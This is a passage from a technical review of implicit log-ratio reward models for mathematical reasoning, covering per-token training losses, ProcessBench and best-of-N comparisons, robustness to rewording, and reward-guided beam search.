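$$L_{\text{IPVRM}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,l\,\log\sigma(\bar v_t-m)+(1-l)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t+m)\big)\Big]$$

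This loss has a term for every token position, whereas the cross-entropy loss has one for the whole solution. The per-token loss pushes the scores of prefixes above a margin m for correct solutions and below −m for wrong ones. Gao and colleagues use β = 10 and m = 5, so reaching the margin requires an average log-ratio of 0.5 per token. A correct solution can't reach it if its tokens already have a geometric mean probability above 0.61 under the reference model, because no probability can exceed 1. The loss therefore keeps pushing the scores of such solutions upward.

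The labels look wrong at first. The first step of the shirt solution is correct, but the loss treats it as part of a failure. The label is legitimate as a record of what happened when a generator continued from that prefix. If the generator succeeds from a prefix 70% of the time, about 70% of sampled solutions that pass through it have the label 1. Without a margin, the average loss for this prefix is

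$$-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q),\qquad q=\sigma(\bar v_t)$$

which is lowest at q = 0.7. Training therefore moves the score toward the chance of eventual success. *Math-Shepherd* estimates the same kind of quantity by sampling several completions from each step, while IPVRM uses the rest of the training solution as a single completion. One completion is a noisy estimate, and long prefixes rarely appear twice in the data, so the tuned model has to average over similar prefixes from different solutions.

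Like the labels in *Math-Shepherd*, the score reflects the chance of reaching a correct final answer, not whether a step is valid. That chance is for the generator that wrote the training solutions, so the score may be wrong for another generator. Applying the logistic function to the score doesn't give a calibrated probability, because training uses a margin and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

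Gao and colleagues tested the method with four base models. They fine-tuned each on demonstrations, sampled five solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model, and paired a right solution with a wrong one for each problem that had both. The comparison includes model pairs trained with DPO and cross-entropy, EndoRM, which computes rewards from the fine-tuned model alone, and Q-RM, an explicit model that learns token scores from pairs of solutions. The table gives the average ProcessBench F1, followed by best-of-N accuracy in percent, averaged over MATH-500 and Minerva Math and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

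| Scorer | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy pair | 25.4 / 25.1 | 42.2 / 46.7 | 27.9 / 8.4 | 30.0 / 20.3 |
| DPO pair | 27.8 / 26.3 | 42.4 / 46.7 | 27.5 / 7.7 | 31.9 / 19.9 |
| EndoRM | 30.6 / 21.2 | 30.8 / 40.5 | 30.2 / 6.0 | 28.8 / 15.9 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 / 27.1 | 45.3 / 47.3 | 27.3 / 8.3 | 37.7 / 19.7 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 / 28.1 | 45.6 / 46.8 | 34.0 / 8.6 | 38.3 / 20.7 |

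The paper's introduction swaps the best-of-N figures of the DPO and cross-entropy pairs for Qwen3-0.6B. Recalculating the averages from individual results confirms 26.3% for DPO and 25.1% for cross-entropy, so DPO is ahead here, as Yuan and colleagues also found.

IPVRM has the highest F1 for all four base models. Its F1 is 13.7 points higher than the cross-entropy pair's for Qwen3-0.6B, but only 3.4 points higher for Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-8B, its best-of-N accuracy is just 0.1 points above the pair's and is lower than Q-RM's. For three of the base models, IPVRM's F1 is at most 0.9 points higher than Q-RM's, so an explicit model trained on similar data can find errors about as well.

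EndoRM's results again show that the two tests measure different things. It has the lowest best-of-N accuracy with every base model, but with the two smallest it has a higher F1 than the DPO and cross-entropy pairs.

The best-of-N results for Qwen3-8B are hard to interpret. On Minerva Math, no scorer exceeded 27.0%, although Gao and colleagues report 30.9% elsewhere for single samples from the same fine-tuned generator. The two experiments may have used different sampling settings. Without a random-choice baseline on the same candidates, the results don't show that any scorer helped on this dataset. On the competition set AMC-23, IPVRM averaged 47.5% and the cross-entropy pair averaged 44.2%, but a single problem changes accuracy by 2.5 points.

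IPVRM differs from the cross-entropy pair in several ways, including the terms for every prefix, division by length, the margin and a much larger β. Of these, Gao and colleagues varied only the margin on its own. Without it, Qwen3-0.6B reached an F1 of 37.0 and a best-of-N accuracy of 26.1%, slightly below the DPO pair's 26.3%. The gain in selection over DPO therefore depends on the margin, while most of the gain in finding errors comes from the other changes. Raising the margin from 5 to 10 left F1 at 39.1 and lowered best-of-N accuracy to 27.5%.

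### Which score and which prefixes

The F1 scores above come from applying the threshold to step scores. With Qwen3-0.6B, Gao and colleagues also tested the rule that Yuan and colleagues used, which relies on prefix scores instead.

| Pair | F1 with prefix scores | F1 with step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

Step scores did better than prefix scores for all three pairs, and the gain was largest for IPVRM. Averaging can explain this, even though the IPVRM loss trains on prefixes. Suppose $\bar v_t$ is 2 after 100 correct tokens, and a mistake should bring it down to −2 by token 120. The sum must fall from 200 to −240, so the 20 new tokens need an average score of −22. Changing a long average this much requires very large step scores, which a threshold can detect easily. The prefix scores in this test were sums, so neither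 column uses the average that the loss trains.

Another experiment gave some prefixes more weight in the loss. Each term's weight either rose in proportion to its token's position or fell as the position increased. The best-of-N figures below are for MATH-500 only.

| Weighting | Qwen3-0.6B, F1 | Qwen3-0.6B, best-of-N | Llama-3.2-1B, F1 | Llama-3.2-1B, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on late prefixes | 37.2 | 46.5% | 32.4 | 15.3% |
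| Equal weights | 39.1 | 45.2% | 34.0 | 14.3% |
| More weight on early prefixes | 40.1 | 43.1% | 35.3 | 14.2% |

Emphasising early prefixes made the scores better at finding errors but worse at selecting solutions, and emphasising late prefixes did the reverse. This makes sense because the first errors in ProcessBench tend to occur early, whereas best-of-N needs an accurate score for the whole solution. The differences are modest, but the weightings ranked the same way for both base models. A team that needs scores for both tasks might want a separate weighting for each.

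Gao and colleagues also directly tested how well the scores predict success. They cut solutions to MATH-500 problems at random points, took the five most likely next tokens and had the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B complete each branch once. Across 2,500 branches, the prefix score predicted a correct answer with an AUC of 0.64, meaning that a randomly chosen successful branch had a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The change in score from the next token alone had a correlation of only 0.02 with success.

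Both figures are hard to interpret. The AUC pools branches from different problems, so part of it may come from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. A good score would probably also have a correlation near zero, because one token rarely decides whether a solution succeeds. If single tokens typically change the true chance of success by three percentage points and a third of branches succeed, even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with the outcome of one completion. With 2,500 branches, the standard error is about 0.02, so the result is compatible with either no relation or a weak one.

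Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the effect of difficulty. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* makes this comparison on chat preferences, scoring only the first half of each response. A DPO pair based on Qwen3-0.6B gave the preferred response the higher score in 73.6% of cases, compared with 78.2% when it scored full responses. An ordinary reward model from the same checkpoint reached 48.0% on half responses, which is no better than chance. Prefix scores can therefore be informative long before a response ends, even if training used only the total score. This result may not extend to mathematical errors, because an error may appear only once, while differences in style are often visible from the first lines of a chat answer.

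Reinforcement learning provides an indirect test, because misleading step scores should make a generator learn worse. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, a method that compares the grades of several solutions to the same problem. With grades alone, the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 14.5%. Adding step scores from the cross-entropy pair lowered this to 13.3%, and scores from the DPO pair lowered it to 14.0%, while scores from IPVRM raised it to 16.3%. IPVRM also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 33.5% to 36.3%, but the gains for the two Llama models were at most half a percentage point.

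They then used the scores to adjust the probabilities of other likely next tokens as well as the sampled one, which raised the two Qwen models' results to 16.7% and 37.7%. The pair had to learn from the generator's new samples during this process, and its updates were unstable without a correction for unequal numbers of right and wrong solutions. With the small Llama, uncorrected updates pushed the pair's accuracy close to chance. With Qwen3-0.6B, the correction raised the generator's final accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%.

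### Released pairs and explicit models

ProcessBench results from different papers are comparable only if the scorers have similar base models and the tests use similar rules. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* tested the EurusPRM pairs alongside explicit models of the same size and family. The first two number columns below show the two accuracies used to compute F1 on GSM8K.

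| Scorer | Training labels | GSM8K, errors found | GSM8K, correct solutions accepted | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Whole solutions | 46.9% | 42.0% | 23.1 | 31.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole solutions | 51.2% | 44.0% | 20.9 | 31.3 |
| Explicit, *Math-Shepherd* data | Steps, from completions | 46.4% | 95.9% | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Explicit, PRM800K data | Steps, from people | 53.1% | 95.3% | 44.3 | 56.5 |
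| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps, from completions and a judge | 72.0% | 96.4% | 66.3 | 73.5 |

The log-ratio pairs average slightly higher than the explicit model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels but far lower than the other two. On GSM8K, their main weakness is false alarms. EurusPRM-Stage2 finds nearly as many errors as the model trained on human labels, but reports an error in 56% of the correct solutions.

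The last model in the table was trained on a large, carefully filtered dataset. Its step labels came from sampled completions, and solutions stayed in the data only if a 72-billion-parameter judge located the same error. Its results therefore show what good step labels can achieve, but they don't isolate the effect of the log-ratio.

The test format may explain some of the pairs' low scores. Numbering the steps raised F1 in PRIME-RL's own error-finding test, where a pair scored as high as 67.0 on GSM8K problems, compared with the 44.3 and 47.3 calculated from the table.

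*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* makes a closer comparison using Llama-3.1-8B. Its method, temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), trains an explicit reward model on pairs of solutions. Two added penalties pull the output at each token toward the final output and toward the output at the next token. The training pairs for TCRM and for the log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues came from the same reasoning data, and neither method used step labels.

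| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO pair | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Cross-entropy pair | 67.6 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| DPO, scored without the reference | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| Cross-entropy, scored without the reference | 51.2 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 39.1 |
| TCRM | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |

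TCRM leads the DPO pair by only 1.7 points, so with equal data the log-ratio is nearly as good as a separate output for scoring. Removing the reference model from the DPO pair lowers F1 by 14.4 points on GSM8K but raises it by 10.0 on Omni-MATH, and the average obscures these opposite changes. Whether to keep the reference therefore depends on how difficult the problems are.

Two explicit models from RLHFlow, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged only 28.4 and 26.6 on the same benchmark, despite training on step labels from sampled completions. Part of the log-ratio pairs' lead probably comes from how the models were tested, since the pairs' scoring rule and threshold were tuned on GSM8K, while the RLHFlow results came from verdicts with no such tuning.

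Solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake are the hardest cases for training on outcomes, because their labels train the model to give them high scores. ProcessBench contains 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH. EurusPRM-Stage2 located the error in 20.8% of them, compared with 28.2% for the explicit model trained on human labels and 56.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The explicit model trained on Math-Shepherd labels located it in only 1.2%. Some of EurusPRM-Stage2's successes may come from its general tendency to report errors.

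Gan and colleagues concluded in 2026 that step labels are particularly important for ProcessBench, whereas the labels had added only 0.2 points in their best-of-N test. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the highest overall F1 in their comparison, although their own explicit model, RSP, scored 4.2% higher on the MATH part.

A prompted language model can also check a solution step by step. In the 2024 tests by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached an average F1 of 87.9, higher than any of the reward models above. However, o1-mini has to generate reasoning for every solution it checks, while scoring with a log-ratio takes only one forward pass over the solution with each of the two models.

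## Why scores become less reliable on unfamiliar text

Developers usually train a log-ratio pair on solutions from one generator, in one format and on one range of problems, but may then use it on text that differs in any of these respects. Both log-ratio pairs and explicit reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. Log-ratio pairs are also sensitive to rewording, because their scores depend on the probabilities of a solution's exact tokens. In controlled experiments, they judged reworded text less accurately than explicit models did, but often did as well or better on a new subject.

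### Training on one preference dataset and testing on others

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open how well a DPO-trained model generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) by training both kinds of scorer from the same checkpoints. Their explicit model has an added output layer that gives one score for a whole response. They trained each model on one of three collections of chat preferences (Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback), then measured how often it scored the preferred response above the rejected one. The table gives this accuracy in percent, averaged over the three training collections.

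| Starting model | Same collection, log-ratio | Same collection, explicit | Five other collections, log-ratio | Five other collections, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

On familiar data the two kinds of model are equally accurate on average. On other collections the log-ratio pairs are about three points less accurate, and the largest deficit Lin and colleagues report is seven points. With Gemma-2B, however, the log-ratio pair was more accurate in 4 of the 15 combinations of training collection and unfamiliar test collection.

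These collections differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers and had GPT-4 choose the better ones. The explicit model did better in both tests. The second test most resembles giving a verifier solutions from a new generator.

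Another experiment used the scores to choose training pairs. In each round, a Gemma-2B model wrote eight responses per prompt, the scorer picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit scorer and to 11.1% with the log-ratio.

None of the training collections focused on reasoning, and the results on reasoning tests were inconsistent. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the Gemma-2B log-ratio pair scored 11.6 points higher than the explicit model after training on Arena, but 11.2 points lower after training on UltraFeedback.

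### Rewording and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made a closer comparison that included mathematics. They trained log-ratio and explicit reward models on the same data with the same pairwise loss, starting from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used either 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong maths solutions. Both kinds of model ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so differences on new data don't come from a worse fit to the training data.

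Each test set had 200 pairs. GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. The maths and code pairs came from RewardBench and RewardMATH. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs for each of the six starting models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
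| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1 | 97.2 |
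| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 |

The explicit model is far ahead on paraphrased chat, but it was already 10.6 points ahead on the original responses. The explicit model lost 6.5 points after paraphrasing and the log-ratio pair lost 6.7, so the gap hardly widened. Razin and colleagues attribute the initial gap to wording too, since held-out responses also express familiar content in new words. The small training set probably contributed as well. Lin and colleagues trained on far more UltraFeedback pairs, and their explicit models led by at most 2.7 points on held-out pairs.

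The log-ratio failed much more clearly on maths. After training on RewardMATH, both kinds of model were almost perfect on held-out pairs, but the log-ratio model fell to 51.5%, barely above chance, on the RewardBench maths pairs. Razin and colleagues classify this as a change of wording because the subject is the same, but the RewardBench pairs are not paraphrases of the training pairs and may differ in other ways, such as the kinds of errors they contain. The log-ratio models trained on chat did better on these pairs, reaching 73.7%, probably because the models trained on maths had learned features peculiar to RewardMATH.

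The log-ratio held up well on new subjects. After training on chat, it led by 22.4 points on RewardBench maths and 7.6 on code, and it tied on RewardMATH. After training on maths, it led by 13.6 points on code, while both kinds of model were slightly below chance on chat. Razin and colleagues leave explaining these leads to future work. With 200 pairs, the standard error of one accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 points, so the gap in French could be due to chance, but the largest gaps are too big for that.

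### How one update changes the score of another solution

Updating the model on one pair of solutions also changes the scores of solutions outside the training data. Razin and colleagues derive these changes assuming that only the model's last layer learns. The earlier layers then turn each text into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, that stays the same during training. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

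The explicit model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation of the problem and the complete solution. Let h(y) be this representation for a solution y. One update on a right solution y⁺ and a wrong solution y⁻ changes the score of another solution ȳ by

$$\eta g\,\big\langle h(\bar y),\,h(y^{+})-h(y^{-})\big\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate and g is a positive factor that shrinks as the scores of the two training solutions move apart. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The score of ȳ rises if its representation aligns more closely with the right solution's representation than with the wrong one's. The words of ȳ affect the result only through its representation.

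In the log-ratio model, the last layer turns the representation of the text so far into a logit for each possible next token. Suppose two solutions to a discount problem both begin "The price", then the correct one continues with "falls" and the wrong one with "rises". The table shows how one update affects four possible next words. The probabilities and the two-number representations are invented, and both columns of changes omit constant factors.

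| Next word | Probability before | Change in log-ratio | Representation of solution | Change in explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls (right, in training) | 0.5 | +0.7 | (0.9, 0.3) | +0.45 |
| drops (right, reworded) | 0.2 | −0.3 | (0.8, 0.4) | +0.32 |
| rises (wrong, in training) | 0.2 | −1.3 | (0.2, 0.9) | −0.40 |
| climbs (wrong, reworded) | 0.1 | −0.3 | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.27 |

The update raises the logit of "falls" by one unit, lowers that of "rises" by one unit and leaves the other two unchanged. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, every word's log-probability also decreases by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 units. The correct paraphrase "drops" therefore loses as much log-probability as the incorrect "climbs". The reference model doesn't change, so the log-ratios change by the same amounts as the log-probabilities. The log-ratio model has learned to distinguish "falls" from "rises",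 but not "drops" from "climbs". The explicit model raises the score of "drops" and lowers that of "climbs", because their representations resemble those of the training solutions with the same meaning.

In a longer solution, every token of ȳ interacts with every token of the two training solutions. For small updates, the change in the log-ratio score is approximately

$$\eta g\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho^{+}_{kl}\big\langle h_k,h^{+}_l\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho^{-}_{kl}\big\langle h_k,h^{-}_l\big\rangle\Big]$$

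where h_k represents the text before the k-th token of ȳ, and h_l⁺ and h_l⁻ represent the text before the l-th token of each training solution. The coefficient ρ lies between −2 and 2. It is positive if the two tokens are the same. If they differ it can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms are. Training on a right solution can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase, and training against a wrong solution can raise the score of the same mistake in other words.

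Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, the log-ratio model's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at 50%, however long training lasts. The explicit model can rank such tokens correctly if their representations reflect their meaning. In practice training changes all the layers, so some of what the log-ratio model learns carries over to new words. This is consistent with its 57.9% accuracy on paraphrased chat.

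They also tested the mechanism on a simple task. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to score the agreeing ones higher. On reworded answers, the explicit models were always right, while the log-ratio models were right only about 2% of the time. The choice of words probably made this result more extreme. Both reworded agreeing answers begin with "My", as do two of the four disagreeing training answers, so training would have lowered the reworded answers' scores from the first word.

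### Whether a verifier must be able to generate solutions

Another explanation for the log-ratio's weaker generalisation is that the tuned model can also write solutions. Raising a correct solution's score means raising the probability that the tuned model would write it, so the model might have to learn to solve problems before it can verify answers. An explicit model only has to verify answers, which is often easier.

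Razin and colleagues prove that a tuned model and its reference model can verify solutions through their log-ratio even if the tuned model rarely generates right ones. The log-ratio score can place every right solution at least δ above every wrong one even if tuning multiplies the total probability of right solutions by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this factor is 7.4. If the reference model writes a right solution once in a billion samples, the tuned model needs to write one only about seven times in a billion.

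They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained both kinds of model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid and an invalid route, and tested them on 200 more. The log-ratio model picked the valid route in 99.3% of the tests and the explicit model in 98.0%. The tuned log-ratio model then generated one route for each training and test network, and none was valid. The task is artificial, but it shows that a log-ratio pair can verify solutions accurately without being able to generate them. The DPO pair of Yuan and colleagues is a less extreme case. Tuning made the model much worse at solving problems, but the pair still selected solutions well.

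Two other differences between the models do not explain the gap either. An explicit model scores a response only after processing all of it, whereas the log-ratio also depends on representations of unfinished text. But when Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model on the average representation over all tokens, it was still more robust to rewording than the log-ratio model. The log-ratio also uses a reference model, but a version trained without one was just as sensitive to rewording.

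### Later confirmation and qualifications

Razin and colleagues confirm the finding of Lin and colleagues for reworded text but not for new subjects. Yong Lin co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, found a similar gap with released models. An explicit reward model built on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B picked the more suitable of two responses 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the log-ratio of the corresponding DPO model. Their benchmark tests whether a response has the style the user asked for, such as a plain explanation or a technical one, so the result is weak evidence about correctness. They also did not train the two models for this comparison, so the training data may differ.

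However, *RM-Bench*, whose wrong responses contain subtle errors, found that DPO log-ratio scores did better than those of comparable explicit classifiers. Explicit models can also fail on reworded text. *reWordBench* (2025) found that small changes that preserve meaning can greatly reduce the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance.

In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues' best-of-N results are also better than you would expect from the paraphrase tests. Their DPO pair improved selection even for generators that had not written its training solutions. All the candidates for a problem came from one generator, so unfamiliar wording may have affected the scores of right and wrong solutions alike.

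### Checks for a pair and remedies

One can test sensitivity to wording by having a language model reword one right and one wrong solution to each of a few hundred problems, then comparing how often the right solution scores higher before and after rewording. Razin and colleagues asked for minimal word overlap when rewording chat responses, and 39 of the 40 they inspected kept their meaning. Mathematical solutions also need a check that the rewording didn't change a number or correct the error in the wrong solution.

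Scoring several rewordings of each solution also shows how much the score depends on wording. Suppose right solutions score 0.3 higher than wrong ones on average, and the scores of one solution's rewordings have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the scores are normally distributed and nothing else affects them, a right solution outscores a wrong one only 70% of the time, compared with 98% if the standard deviation is 0.1.

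Formatting needs a separate test that changes only the blank lines, step numbers or Markdown. PRIME-RL found that numbering the steps made one released pair substantially better at locating errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* omits its usual step separators when it trains a log-ratio pair, because extra tokens would change the probabilities the score depends on.

*RM-Bench* has a useful design for testing style and length together. Each right and wrong response comes in a concise, a detailed and a detailed Markdown version, and pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per problem. In the maths part, these versions average about 320, 500 and 720 tokens. Comparisons within one style measure how well a scorer detects errors. Comparisons between a concise right response and a more elaborate wrong one test whether style outweighs correctness. Skywork-Reward,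 an explicit reward model, was right only 46.6% of the time when the wrong response had the more elaborate style.

Testing a score on a second generator requires labelled solutions from both generators to the same problems. The test first measures accuracy within each generator's solutions, then compares correct solutions from the new generator with wrong ones from the familiar generator. If accuracy is low only in the mixed comparison, the score probably favours familiar style. Scores trained on demonstrations are especially prone to this. An explicit model trained on the same labels serves as a control. If both models lose accuracy on the new solutions, the errors in those solutions may be harder to detect.

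One can test whether high scores follow length by computing the correlation between score and length for each problem, using only the correct solutions. One can also list the tokens that contribute most to a high log-ratio score. If these are mostly connecting phrases and formatting rather than numbers and operations, the score probably depends on wording. A bad result can also come from using a different reference model than the one used in training, so it helps to rule this out before blaming unfamiliar text. *RewardBench* found that replacing the reference model with a similar but different base model reduced a DPO model's accuracy to about chance.

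The remedy depends on which check fails. If scores are sensitive to wording, one remedy is to train the model to give paraphrases similar scores. *reWordBench* did this with explicit models and roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult set of chat responses. For a log-ratio pair, one could add reworded solutions to the training data with their original labels, which requires no new grading. The token mechanism suggests this would help, but none of these experiments tests it.

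When the generator changes, the natural remedy is to retrain the verifier on the new generator's graded solutions, as PRIME does continually. Adding a loss that keeps good responses probable may be counterproductive. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tested two DPO variants that do this on several preference datasets, two of which were absent from training. The variants' log-ratios lost more accuracy than those of the other methods.

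A larger change is to score a token outside the solution. Razin and colleagues also trained models to answer whether a solution is correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on RewardMATH, these models reached 91.8% on the RewardBench maths pairs, compared with 51.5% for the log-ratio. Yang and colleagues' method uses the log-ratio of one special token placed after the solution. It might be similarly robust, because the solution's wording affects that token only through the representation of the whole text.

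## Guiding beam and tree search with partial scores

Reranking uses as much compute on a solution that goes wrong in its first line as on one that is right throughout. A search can drop bad starts early and use the compute on better ones, provided the prefix score distinguishes good starts from bad. Searches guided by log-ratios have beaten best-of-N on chat and summarisation tasks, but few experiments cover mathematics. Search also relies more on the score's accuracy than reranking does.

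### Chunk-level beam search

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, describe a beam search with three settings. W is the number of partial solutions that the search keeps, K is the number of continuations it samples for each, and L is the number of tokens in a continuation, or chunk. It works as follows:

1. Start with W copies of the problem and no solution text.
2. Have the generator sample K chunks of up to L tokens for each unfinished partial solution, which gives up to WK longer ones.
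3. Compute the prefix score of each.
4. Keep the W partial solutions with the highest scores. Finished solutions compete with the scores they already have.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all W are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

A program should add a finished solution to the candidates only once per round, since K copies of it could otherwise fill the beam. With W = 1 and chunks long enough to hold a whole solution, the procedure is best-of-N with N = K. With one-token chunks and every token in the vocabulary as a candidate, it is ordinary beam search.

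Here is one round with W = 2, K = 3, L = 50 and β = 1. The scores are invented.

| Partial solution | Score before | Log-ratio of new chunk | Score after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first chunk | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| A, second chunk | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 | No |
| A, third chunk | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | No |
| B, first chunk | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | Yes |
| B, second chunk | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | No |
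| B, third chunk | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | No |

B was behind A before the round but leads after it. Ranking by the new chunk alone would have kept two continuations of B and dropped A, because B's third chunk scored 0.4 and A's best scored only 0.3.

The generator produces 6 × 50 = 300 tokens in this round, and each of the two scoring models processes them, for a total of 600 scored tokens. If solutions are 400 tokens long, the search takes eight rounds and generates 2,400 tokens, the same number as best-of-6. It also scores the same 4,800 tokens as best-of-6, but only if the scoring models cache their internal results for earlier text. If they reprocess each partial solution from the beginning in every round, they score 21,600 tokens. In general, reprocessing multiplies the number of scored solution tokens by (R + 1)/2, where R is the number of rounds, and reprocessing the problem text adds more.

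A model uses about two floating-point operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and two scoring models of that size, each token of the search therefore takes three times as much compute as a token of plain sampling. Replacing the two scoring models with one explicit process reward model of the same size would reduce this to twice as much. The log-ratio also takes only twice as much if the generator is the reference model, because the software can record the reference probabilities while sampling, before it applies any temperature. These counts leave out waiting time, which short chunks increase because the generator has to stop more often for scoring.

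### Steering a larger generator

The generator only has to supply text, so it can be much larger than the two models that score it. Zhou and colleagues use this to improve large models without tuning them. If the generator has a different vocabulary, the program decodes each partial solution to text and retokenizes it for the scoring models. The method doesn't need the generator's probabilities, so it also works with models available only through an API. APIs usually reprocess the whole context at each call, so Zhou and colleagues used long chunks of 100 tokens for these models.

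An older method, emulated fine-tuning, adds the small pair's log-ratio to the large model's log-probability for each possible next token and samples from the resulting distribution. It needs a shared vocabulary and full access to the large model's probabilities.

Scoring with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models adds only about 20% to the operations of a 70-billion-parameter generator. The weakness is that the prefix score averages over completions by the small reference model, which may fail from a prefix that the large generator would finish easily.

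### Experiments on preferences and style

The simplest tests in *Weak-to-Strong Search* are writing positive movie reviews and summarising Reddit posts. Zhou and colleagues tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with DPO on artificial preferences from a "gold" reward model. They then used the log-ratio between the models after and before DPO to steer four generators with 774 million to 8 billion parameters. They compared a search with W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5 with best-of-16 by the same log-ratio, and graded the outputs with the gold reward model.

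On summaries, the search beat every other method that leaves the generator untuned and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. On reviews, emulated fine-tuning with a well-chosen strength beat the search where the models' vocabularies were compatible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing sentiment takes only small wording changes, such as replacing "hate" with "love", which token-by-token adjustment handles well. Each test measures how well a search finds text that one automatic grader scores highly. The summary grader agreed with human choices on only 73.6% of validation pairs.

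Zhou and colleagues ran a harder test on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own. They used two published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, and set N = WK for best-of-N. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent.

| Generator | W, K, L | One sample | Zephyr, best-of-N | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-N | Tulu, search |
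|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 4, 4, 30 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 2, 2, 30 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4, 4, 30 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2, 2, 30 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 2, 2, 100 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

The tuned Zephyr and Tulu models win only 13.2% and 9.5% of comparisons when they write the answers themselves, yet both pairs improved a 70-billion-parameter model that wins 34.4%. The search beat best-of-N in all ten cases, but by an average of 1.7 points, which hardly fits the "great margins" that Zhou and colleagues claim. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so several of the individual leads could be due to chance. Best-of-N achieved about two thirds of the search's gain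 over one sample with the Zephyr pair, and about one third with the Tulu pair.

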